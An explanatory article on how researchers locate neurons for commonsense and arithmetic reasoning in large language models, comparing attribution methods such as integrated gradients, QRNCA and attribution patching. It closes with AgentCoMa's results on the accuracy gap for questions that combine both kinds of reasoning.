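# Neurons for commonsense and mathematical reasoning in large language models, and what happens to them when a question needs both

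## Neurons, reasoning types and compound questions

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts contain hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for others.

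Does a model use different neurons for arithmetic and commonsense reasoning? And when a question needs both, does the model use both sets of neurons? *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put the second question in its current form. It tested 61 models on questions that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step, and average accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points lower than on the separate steps. In the two models whose neurons were examined, the neurons used for the combined questions overlapped with the arithmetic neurons but hardly with the commonsense ones.

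### What a neuron is

While a transformer processes a token, it keeps a running vector for that token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, write the feed-forward part of a current model as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(X) = \left(XW^U \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(XW^G)\right)W^D$$

Here $X$ has $n$ rows, one for each token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of the running vector. The matrices $W^U$ and $W^G$ have $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and $W^D$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

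The layer has $m$ neurons. Neuron $i$ consists of column $i$ of $W^U$ (its input weights), column $i$ of $W^G$ (its gate weights) and row $i$ of $W^D$ (its output vector). The layer takes the dot product of the token's vector with the gate weights and applies SiLU to it. It multiplies the result by the dot product of the token's vector with the input weights to get the neuron's activation, a single number for each token. The layer then multiplies the output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

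A gate score of 3 and an input score of −2 give an activation of about −5.7. If the gate score is −6, the activation is close to zero for any moderate input score. A gated neuron can therefore add or subtract its output vector depending on the context, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

Shazeer introduced this gated design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, Llama and Qwen model families adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Many older models had no gate. In the OPT models that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting it as inactive.

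*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a running vector of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward width of 14,336 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model therefore has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Each has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters.

Researchers have a reason to look for units in the activations rather than in the vector that the feed-forward part returns to the residual stream. SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, which gives the individual activations a special status that the coordinates of the output vector lack. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for the model's choice of verb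 when they used activations.

### Commonsense, arithmetic and a garage

In AgentCoMa the commonsense step is a choice among several options that takes everyday knowledge from outside the question. The arithmetic step is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Alazraki and colleagues call a question with both steps "compositional"; a plainer name is compound question. They supply each one with two sub-questions that isolate its steps. One of their examples concerns tidying a garage:

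| | Information given | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound question | 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower, 7 screwdrivers; electrical items belong in a weatherproof cabinet | How many items go in the cabinet? | 5 |
| Commonsense sub-question | The same tools and the same rule, without the numbers | Which items go in the cabinet? | Drill, extension cords, leaf blower |
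| Arithmetic sub-question | The same tools with their numbers; drill, cords and leaf blower belong in the cabinet | How many items go in the cabinet? | 5 |

The drill, the three cords and the leaf blower make five. A model that skips the commonsense step and adds up everything in the garage gets 18. The arithmetic sub-question repeats most of the compound question and has the same answer, whereas the commonsense sub-question contains no numbers and its answer is a list. For that reason alone, it would be unsurprising if the neurons for the compound question somewhat resembled those for the arithmetic one.

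Studies use the term "arithmetic" fairly consistently, but not "commonsense." Following an earlier survey of the field, Alazraki and colleagues include temporal, spatial, social and causal reasoning, as well as common knowledge, such as the fact that France is in Europe. One of their sample questions depends on knowing that people mop tiles and not carpet, which is knowledge about the physical world. Others depend on knowledge of categories, such as knowing that flu is a viral disease, that lunges are strength training, or that Argentina and Brazil share a continent.

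Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead sort 46 tasks into language, formal, physical and social reasoning. The formal group includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Questions about buoyancy or temperature are physical, and questions about what someone feels or believes are social. Hypernymy, the relation between a word and the wider category it belongs to, comes under language. Deciding that a leaf blower is an electrical item could belong to either the physical or the language group. A result about "commonsense neurons" in one study may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

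### Responding, contributing and being needed

If a neuron takes a large value while a model processes the garage question, that shows only that the neuron responds to the input. To say that the neuron contributes to the answer is a further claim, that its value pushes the model towards "5". To say that the neuron is necessary is a stronger claim still, that the model would get the question wrong without it.

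Many things other than reasoning can make a neuron fire. Voita and colleagues found neurons in the OPT models that fire on variants of a single word, such as "school", and others that fire at certain positions in the text regardless of content. A position-sensitive neuron could be active in every arithmetic question of a certain length without helping to compute the answer.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference between responding to a question and contributing to its answer. They selected neurons in Llama-2-7B by several methods, boosted or suppressed them, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then divided the effect on the questions used to select the neurons by the effect on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect their own questions no more than unrelated ones. Neurons with high activations had a ratio of 1.0 on school subjects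 such as biology and physics. Neurons chosen by estimated contribution, after filtering out those that recur for many different questions, had a ratio of 4.4 when boosted and 5.6 when suppressed. The filter mattered, since a simpler contribution score without it also gave a ratio of 1.0 on the school subjects.

An estimate of contribution is called an attribution. One common version starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. Han and colleagues use pairs such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they compute

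$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$$

The term in brackets is the change in the neuron's activation $z_i$ between the two inputs. The gradient $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one responds to a tiny change in that activation. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the two sums and the answer is sensitive to that activation. The calculation covers every neuron at once, so it takes little compute. It assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which is only approximately true in a network with many nonlinear functions like SiLU.

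Ablation directly tests whether a neuron affects the model's answer by replacing the neuron's activation and letting the model finish its computation. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on the other member of a minimal pair. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the network in a state that no real input produces, so errors may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of that neuron's contribution. Using the average reduces this problem.

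Replacing a neuron's value with its value on the other prompt of a minimal pair disturbs the network least, but it tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. For example, a neuron that signals "this is an addition" might have the same value for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. Swapping the two values would then change nothing, even if the model could not add without that neuron. The attribution score above misses such a neuron for the same reason.

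Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside a chosen set of neurons to test whether the behaviour survives (faithfulness), then ablate the set itself to test whether the behaviour disappears (completeness). For subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, counting the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. On questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

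Most neurons are dispensable for any given token. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) masked the 70% of neurons with the lowest activations, chosen anew at each token and in each layer, and performance hardly declined. It could mask 80% when it ranked neurons by the size of the vector each one adds to the layer's output. The second ranking does better because a neuron with a modest activation can still have a large effect if its output vector is long.

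### Neurons with several functions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so phrases like "arithmetic neuron" can wrongly suggest that a neuron has only one job. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected the texts that most strongly activate individual neurons, then used a group of language-model agents to describe the patterns, split the descriptions into simple conditions and cluster them by meaning. In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it found between 4.5 and 5.5 distinct meanings per neuron on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The exact counts depend on how finely the clustering separates meanings, and they cover only what activates each neuron most strongly.

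The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed using very small networks. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons. Two features that rarely occur in the same text can share a neuron with little harm, because the model seldom has to tell them apart. The same small networks produced neurons with a single clear meaning, sometimes in the same layer as polysemantic ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition as a hypothesis.

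If a neuron helps with both addition and dates, for example, ablating it harms both, but a list of "addition neurons" will still include it. A task-specific neuron is therefore one that matters much more for one task than for others on a stated measure, though it may also have other uses.

### How much two sets of neurons overlap

Once researchers have a set of neurons for each task, they need a number for how similar two sets are. Han and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

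$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The value means little without knowing what chance would produce. Suppose each neuron has a probability $p$ of landing in set $A$ and, independently, the same probability of landing in set $B$. It lands in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. Among the neurons in at least one set, the expected share in both is

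$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved the general form of this result, for sets of unequal size, in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted to judge whether two species share habitats more often than chance predicts.

The overlap expected by chance depends heavily on how many neurons a study selects. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1%, which in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would be 459 neurons. Two random sets of that size have an expected overlap of 0.05% and share less than one neuron on average. If a study instead selects 40% of all neurons for each task, the expected overlap is 25%. An overlap of 3% is thus about sixty times the chance level in the first case and far below it in the second.

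The reported overlap also depends on the formula. Two sets of 459 neurons with 27 in common have a Jaccard overlap of 3.0%, but dividing the shared neurons by the size of one set gives 5.9%. When the sets differ in size, the Jaccard overlap can be low even if one contains the other. If 100 neurons all lie inside a set of 1,000, it is only 10%.

The location of selected neurons also affects how much they overlap by chance. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four of their domains cluster in the middle and later layers. If two sets of 0.1% both fall within the same quarter of the network, each fills 0.4% of that quarter, and the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. An overlap of 3% is still well above chance, but an overlap of 0.2% could come from the shared location alone.

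## How neurons for a reasoning type are located

The measured overlap between two sets of neurons depends on how researchers chose the sets. They usually score every neuron for a reasoning type and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some scores use only the neurons' activations on the questions, while others also use gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer.

### Scores based on activity

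The simplest score is a neuron's mean activation over all the questions of one type. Computing it takes one run of the model per question and requires no correct answers. Its main weakness is that it also gives high scores to neurons that are active on almost any text. Suppose one neuron averages 4.0 on arithmetic questions and 3.9 on commonsense questions, while another averages 0.6 and 0.0. A ranking by mean activation puts the first neuron near the top of both lists and the second on neither, although only the second neuron's activation differs clearly between the two types.

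Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, found this problem in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. For each of thousands of facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they selected about four neurons by activation and, separately, about four by estimated contribution. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 1.92 neurons chosen by activation, but 0.09 chosen by contribution. The neurons chosen by activation were nearly as active on random texts (2.24 on average) as on texts that mentioned both parts of the fact (2.47). Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct word by 1.5%, compared with 29% for the neurons chosen by contribution.

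In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, highly active neurons affected the answer to a question, but they affected the answers to unrelated questions just as much. Choosing neurons by activation was therefore no better than chance at finding neurons specific to a question.

Comparing how neurons respond to two tasks rules out those that respond equally to both. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to look for neurons specific to recalling a fact or to reasoning, with 60 generated questions about countries, capitals and continents. Thirty test recall by asking for a single fact, such as the capital of France. The other 30 test reasoning by supplying two facts and asking for the conclusion. For example, given that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, the model has to name the continent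 Paris is in.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and 530,432 neurons. The researchers recorded each neuron's gate score at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and counted the neuron as firing if the score was above zero. Their selectivity score is the difference in firing probability between the two types of question:

$$s_i = \left|P(\text{neuron } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{recall}) - P(\text{neuron } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{reasoning})\right|$$

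A neuron that fires on 27 of the 30 recall questions and on 3 of the 30 reasoning questions scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. However, the gate score is only one of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation. If the other factor, the input score, is close to zero, the neuron can fire by this definition and still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

Before ranking neurons by selectivity, Fartale and colleagues discarded those whose values did not differ reliably between the two groups. The difference in means had to exceed one standard deviation, and a rank test had to give a p-value below 0.0001 after correction for the number of neurons tested. This left 163,058 neurons, or 31% of the total, though the share was 63% in layer 4. Many of the most selective neurons fired on nearly every question of one type and almost none of the other. When the researchers repeated the comparison on five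 different splits of the questions, the 50 most selective neurons were selective for the same question type every time.

Such a high count is a reason for caution. With only 30 questions in each group, a neuron can pass such a strict test only if its values for the two types hardly overlap. It seems unlikely that nearly a third of the network specialises that sharply in either recalling a capital or drawing a simple conclusion. Differences in wording are a simpler explanation. The questions came from fixed templates, and the reasoning questions are longer, begin with a condition and mention a continent. A neuron that detects any of these features could separate the two groups without contributing to the reasoning. Splitting the questions differently does not solve this, because every split contains the same templates. The reasoning questions also contain their own answers, so the model might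 copy "Europe" from the prompt.

Firing rates also don't show whether the model's answers depend on these neurons. The paper's abstract reports that disabling "recall circuits" reduced fact retrieval by up to 15% while leaving reasoning intact, and it names both Qwen and Llama models. But the paper describes experiments on only one Qwen model, and its conclusion calls the ablation results inconclusive, so its evidence for task-specific neurons is correlational.

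### Integrated gradients and "knowledge neurons"

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons BERT uses to express a particular fact. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and examined the neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the missing word. Their version of BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons.

Take one of these neurons, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct word when the researchers set the neuron's activation to $w$ and let the model compute everything that follows. Let $\bar{w}$ be the activation that the neuron normally has on this sentence. Silencing the neuron changes the probability from $P(\bar{w})$ to $P(0)$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the difference is

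$$P(\bar{w}) - P(0) = \int_0^{\bar{w}} P'(w)\,dw$$

Replacing $w$ with $\alpha\bar{w}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, gives the score that Dai and colleagues used, known as an integrated gradient:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha$$

The derivative $P'(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the rise in probability per unit of activation when the neuron is at a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal value. The integral averages this slope from zero to the normal value, and multiplying by $\bar{w}$ gives the total change in probability. A score of 0.2 means the neuron adds 20 percentage points to the probability of the correct word.

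The slope at the normal value alone could be misleading. Suppose that

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-3)}}, \qquad \bar{w} = 4$$

The neuron then raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.99. At $w = 4$, however, the curve has almost levelled off and its slope is only 0.013. Multiplying that slope by 4 gives a score of 0.05, which makes a decisive neuron look unimportant. Averaging over the path avoids the error. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by adding up the slopes at $m = 20$ evenly spaced points:

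$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)$$

In the example this gives 0.94, close to the true change of 0.95.

When a program scales one neuron at a time, the score estimates the effect of zero ablation, which two runs of the model would give exactly. Gradients save time when the program scales all the neurons of a layer together, because one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) returns the slope for every neuron. The scores then add up to the effect of silencing the whole layer, so a neuron's score can differ from the effect of silencing it alone. Both methods compare against an activation of zero, so they share the drawback of zero ablation.

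A high score on one sentence could also reflect grammar or word choice rather than the fact, so Dai and colleagues phrased each fact in several ways, nearly nine on average. For each phrasing they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected in most of the phrasings. They started with a cutoff of 70% of phrasings and adjusted it for each kind of fact until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The small number of "knowledge neurons" per fact is partly a result of this setting. Doubling the activations of these neurons raised the probability of the correct word by 31% on average.

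The method works for answers that fit into a single blank, but the answer to the commonsense sub-question about the garage is a list of three items. Dai and colleagues also studied facts rather than reasoning, and left open whether a model can reason with the knowledge it stores this way.

### Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution

Chen and colleagues developed Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA) by adapting integrated gradients to models that generate text from left to right, and to questions with longer answers. Alazraki and colleagues later applied QRNCA to AgentCoMa, so its details affect what their overlap figures mean.

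The first step is to make each question multiple-choice. The wrong options are answers to other questions in the same field, and the prompt instructs the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option. For example, one geography question asks for the term for migration decreasing with distance, and the correct answer, "distance decay", is option C. The method then has to explain only one output token, however long the answer is. Chen and colleagues wrote three prompt templates and shuffled the options to reduce the influence of neurons tied to a particular wording or letter.

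After this conversion, a model would only have to recognise the right list among several to answer the garage sub-question, whereas the original question requires it to produce the list. Different neurons may matter for choosing an option and for writing out the answer.

The second step estimates each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct letter. With the settings that Chen and colleagues used, the score is

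$$\mathrm{na}_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{\bar{f}_{ij}}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\frac{\partial P_j\!\left(\frac{k}{16}\bar{f}_{ij}\right)}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability of the correct letter with template $j$, and $\bar{f}_{ij}$ is the normal input score of neuron $i$ with that template. The inner sum is an integrated gradient with 16 steps instead of 20. The gate stays fixed, so scaling the input score from zero to its normal value scales the activation in proportion. The outer sum is over the three templates. Dividing by $Z$, the total over all neurons, makes scores comparable between questions.

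For each question, the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score form a cluster. The third step gives each neuron a weight that depends on how many clusters it belongs to:

$$\mathrm{ica}_i = \log\frac{|C|}{c_i + 1}$$

$|C|$ is the number of clusters, one for each question, and $c_i$ is the number of clusters that contain neuron $i$. Search engines use a similar formula to give rare words more weight than common ones. With 100 clusters, a neuron found in only one gets a weight of log(100/2) = 3.9, while a neuron found in 29 gets log(100/30) = 1.2.

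The final score is the contribution multiplied by the weight. If the neuron found in 29 clusters has a contribution of 0.010, its final score is 0.012. A neuron found in only one cluster, with a contribution of 0.004, scores 0.016 and ranks higher, even though it contributes less than half as much to the answer.

The last step keeps the 20 neurons with the highest final scores and removes any "common neurons", those found in more than 30% of all clusters. On average, 12.9 neurons remained for each question about a school subject. To see what the common neurons do, Chen and colleagues looked at which tokens these neurons' output vectors favour. One favoured tokens starting with "B", another the names of months and another punctuation marks. Removing such neurons makes sense when the aim is to find neurons for a subject such as biology, but the filter missed some neurons for option letters.

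Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B, with 552 questions from six high-school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They chose the settings using 50 separate biology questions. The ratio of effects on a neuron's own questions to effects on unrelated ones was highest for QRNCA, but the underlying changes in the probability of the correct answer show what the filters cost. These are the figures for the school subjects:

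| Neurons selected by | Doubled: own questions | Doubled: unrelated questions | Set to zero: own questions | Set to zero: unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.03% | −0.03% | +0.06% | +0.11% |
| Activation | +93% | +92% | −45% | −45% |
| Knowledge attribution, adapted to multiple choice | +932% | +922% | −86% | −85% |
| QRNCA without the cluster weight | +2,404% | +983% | −83% | −74% |
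| QRNCA without removing common neurons | +919% | +328% | −59% | −34% |
| Full QRNCA | +77% | +18% | −28% | −5% |

Full QRNCA selects neurons whose effects are much more specific but also much smaller. The filters remove most of the neurons with the largest effects on the answers. Many of the removed neurons probably handle the multiple-choice format, since they matter about equally for unrelated questions in the same format. Some may do work that any question requires, such as processing the question or comparing the options.

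Setting the remaining neurons to zero changed the model's answer in 18.2% of cases on the school subjects, compared with 0.1% for neurons chosen by activation. On the questions in different languages, it had 36 times more effect on the questions the neurons were located for than on unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues obtained similar results with another model, Mistral-7B. In all these tests, the unrelated questions came from a different subject or language, so a neuron that responds to biological vocabulary would pass as easily as one that takes part in biological reasoning. The tests are therefore better evidence that QRNCA finds neurons specific to a topic than that it finds neurons specific to a type of reasoning.

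By design, the cluster weight discounts neurons that reasoning types share. A neuron that contributes to both arithmetic and commonsense questions tends to appear in more clusters than one that contributes to only one type, so the method gives it a lower weight and may remove it altogether. A low overlap between two QRNCA sets is therefore partly a product of the method. Chen and colleagues still found relatively high overlap between related subjects such as biology and geography, so the effect has limits.

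The weight also depends on which other questions are in the collection, so the same neuron can count as irrelevant in one collection and highly specific in another. Suppose a neuron contributes to 40% of addition questions and to no other questions. In a collection of 100 addition questions, it belongs to 40 clusters, so QRNCA discards it as a common neuron. If only 10 of the 100 questions involve addition, it belongs to 4 clusters and gets a weight of log(100/5) = 3.0.

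QRNCA also needs a target answer. Alazraki and colleagues used the correct answer rather than the one the model gave, so when a model gets a question wrong, the score estimates how much each neuron supports an answer the model did not choose.

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) proposes a "static" method that doesn't follow gradients through the network. It finds "value neurons", which contribute directly to the final prediction. A second procedure then finds "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. The distinction could matter for a question that needs both kinds of reasoning. If commonsense neurons determine which tools count as electrical and arithmetic neurons then add them up, the commonsense neurons affect the final number only through the arithmetic ones, so a method limited to direct contributions would miss them.

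### Attribution patching

Integrated gradients compare a neuron's normal activation with zero. Attribution patching instead compares its activations on a minimal pair of questions, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues used this method to compute their score, which multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient. The score approximates the result of activation patching, in which researchers swap the activation and rerun the model. Activation patching gives the exact effect, but it takes a separate run for every neuron and every pair of questions, or 458,752 runs for a single pair in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

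The following example uses the same two sums, whose answers are 101 and 102. The activations and gradients are invented:

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Neuron A responds to the change of operand, and the answer is sensitive to its activation. Its higher activation on 86 + 15 adds an estimated 0.6 to the difference between the model's raw scores for "101" and "102", multiplying the odds of "101" against "102" by about 1.8. The answer is even more sensitive to neuron B, but B has the same activation for both sums, so it scores zero. Neuron C responds most strongly to the change but has almost no effect on the answer. Neuron D has a negative score because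 the change in its activation from 86 + 16 to 86 + 15 favours "102".

Han and colleagues computed such scores at the last token of the prompt, summed them over all the pairs for a task and considered only neurons with a positive total. The two prompts in a pair had to have the same number of tokens. The model also had to answer both correctly, so the scores describe neurons involved in correct answers. When researchers use the correct answer as its target, QRNCA does not require the model to answer correctly.

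The design of the pairs determines which part of a computation the scores describe. In the garage question, changing three extension cords to four changes the answer from 5 to 6 but doesn't affect how the tools are sorted. Replacing the leaf blower with a garden rake changes the answer from 5 to 4, because a rake is not electrical. The first pair would mainly pick out neurons that carry quantities or help to add them, while the second would also pick out neurons that help to decide which tools belong in the cabinet. A researcher who used only the first kind of pair could miss the commonsense step, even in a model that performs it well.

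### How good is the linear estimate?

The assumption that the effect is proportional to the change works well when the change in activation is small or the model's response is nearly linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed what happens otherwise. For a single neuron, the main error is

$$\frac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2$$

where $M$ is the model's preference for one answer over the other, $\delta$ is the change in the neuron's activation, and $M''(a)$ measures how much the response curves at the starting activation $a$. Suppose neuron A starts at its activation of 0.5 on the second sum and researchers raise it by 1.5. With a gradient of 0.40 the estimated effect is 0.60. If the response flattens out with a curvature of −0.2, the correction is ½ × (−0.2) × 1.5² = −0.225, and the better estimate is 0.375.

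Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on each of two tasks, choosing the right name and comparing numbers, and 53% on factual recall. The main cause of the error was how later layers responded to the change, rather than the component's own nonlinearity.

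Errors this large can change which components are selected. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Such errors can occur when attention is saturated, meaning nearly all of a head's attention already falls on one token. A tiny change then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect the attention. *AtP* (2024) found many components that attribution patching missed for this reason, especially among the vectors that determine where a head attends.

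The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of connections between components. The two agreed only loosely ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large on average. As the paper's title suggests, the method can still be useful for locating the parts of a model that matter for a task, since that depends more on ranking the parts well than on estimating the size of their effects accurately.

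These figures probably overstate the problem for neurons. Many of them concern attention heads or connections, whereas Han and colleagues measure neuron activations after the nonlinearity. For such activations, Zhang and Wang found that correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2–7%, compared with 72–90% for attention heads. They attribute the small reduction to the activations' nearly linear effect. Their tests do not show how accurate the estimates are in the models that Han and colleagues used, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

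Adding up scores over many pairs reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a component's errors tend to recur across sets of prompts, and that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Measuring the exact effects of some components on a few prompts can therefore help correct the estimates on other prompts. Another safeguard, which Han and colleagues used, is to ablate the selected neurons and see whether performance falls. This can confirm that those neurons matter, but it can't identify important neurons that the ranking missed.

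### The methods compared

The results of all these methods also depend on which tokens researchers examine. In the garage question, a model might classify each tool while processing its name and only retrieve the result at the end of the prompt. A score computed only at the last token would then miss the neurons that did the classifying. The table lists which token each method examines, what the method measures, and the main things it misses.

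| Method | What it measures | At which token | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | How strongly a neuron responds to one type of question | Any token the researchers choose; the blank in the test by Dai and colleagues | Whether the response is specific to that type, or whether it affects the answer |
| Difference in firing probability | How much more often a neuron fires on one type of question than on another | The last token of the prompt in the study by Fartale and colleagues | Whether reasoning or wording causes the difference, or whether the answer depends on the neuron |
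| Knowledge attribution | The estimated contribution of a neuron's activation, compared with zero, to the probability of the correct word | The blank | Contributions to answers longer than one word |
| QRNCA | The estimated contribution to the correct option letter, with a lower weight for neurons that recur across questions | The point where the model predicts the option letter | The full role of neurons that many questions share, or how the model writes an answer without options |
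| Attribution patching | The estimated effect of swapping a neuron's activation between two similar questions with different answers | The last token of the prompt in the study by Han and colleagues | The role of neurons with the same activation on both questions, or exact effects where the response is strongly curved |

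## Accuracy on questions that need both kinds of reasoning

AgentCoMa measures how often models fail to combine two steps that they can perform separately. Its main measure is the compositionality gap, which is the share of items for which a model answers both sub-questions correctly minus the share of compound questions it answers correctly. The gap was large for every open-weight model in the 2025 tests. But it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from mixing two kinds of reasoning, because the compound questions also differ from their sub-questions in other ways.

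### How the test works

The benchmark has 260 items, 80 for development and 180 for testing. They cover housework, online shopping, science experiments, tasks for a smart assistant and travel planning. Each domain has 36 test items, divided equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One shopping question gives the prices of long-life milk, yoghurt, mozzarella and ham, and asks for the cost of 20 items that can be stored at room temperature. Only the milk qualifies, so the answer is 20 × £1.50 = £30.

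People with postgraduate training in computing wrote the items by hand. Alazraki and colleagues had first tried to generate some with GPT-4o, but its questions revealed the commonsense step. For example, a question about how long it would take to vacuum some armchairs stated that the leather ones need wiping instead. For each human-written item, a second expert checked that the commonsense step required knowledge from outside the question, then solved the item. If the expert's answer differed from the writer's, the team corrected or rewrote the item.

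The models wrote out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each prompt began with two worked examples. One gives the number of restaurants in Kuala Lumpur, Albuquerque and Dubai and asks how many the Asian cities have combined. Its answer first picks out the Asian cities and then adds up their restaurants, so the models had seen how to split a compound question into steps.

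A program checked the numerical answers, and GPT-4o judged the answers to the commonsense sub-questions. A human expert reviewed 200 of GPT-4o's judgements and found that 94% were right. About 5% of the answers GPT-4o accepted were wrong, and about 7% of those it rejected were right. Since it accepted far more answers than it rejected, the commonsense scores may be three or four points too high on average, which would explain only a small part of the gap.

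### Results for open-weight models and people

The 61 models were all open-weight, with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters. The median model answered both sub-questions correctly for nearly 75% of items, but only 42% of the compound questions. The table shows five of the 16 models that the paper discusses in detail, with all figures in per cent except the gap, which is in percentage points:

| | Commonsense | Arithmetic | Both sub-questions | Compound question | Gap |
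|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralReasoner 4B | 82.2 | 87.8 | 73.9 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 28.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Average of 16 models | 88.1 | 89.9 | 79.8 | 51.1 | 28.7 |
| Non-expert people | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 | −3.9 |

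Across all 61 models, the gap ranged from 12.8 points for EXAONE Deep 2.4B to 41.1 for OLMo2 32B. EXAONE Deep 2.4B answered both sub-questions correctly for only 36% of items, so its score had little room to fall, and its small gap does not indicate skill at combining steps. Llama 3.3 70B had the best compound score. Larger models usually did better, though Qwen3 32B scored 56.7% on the compound questions, below the smaller Qwen3 14B.

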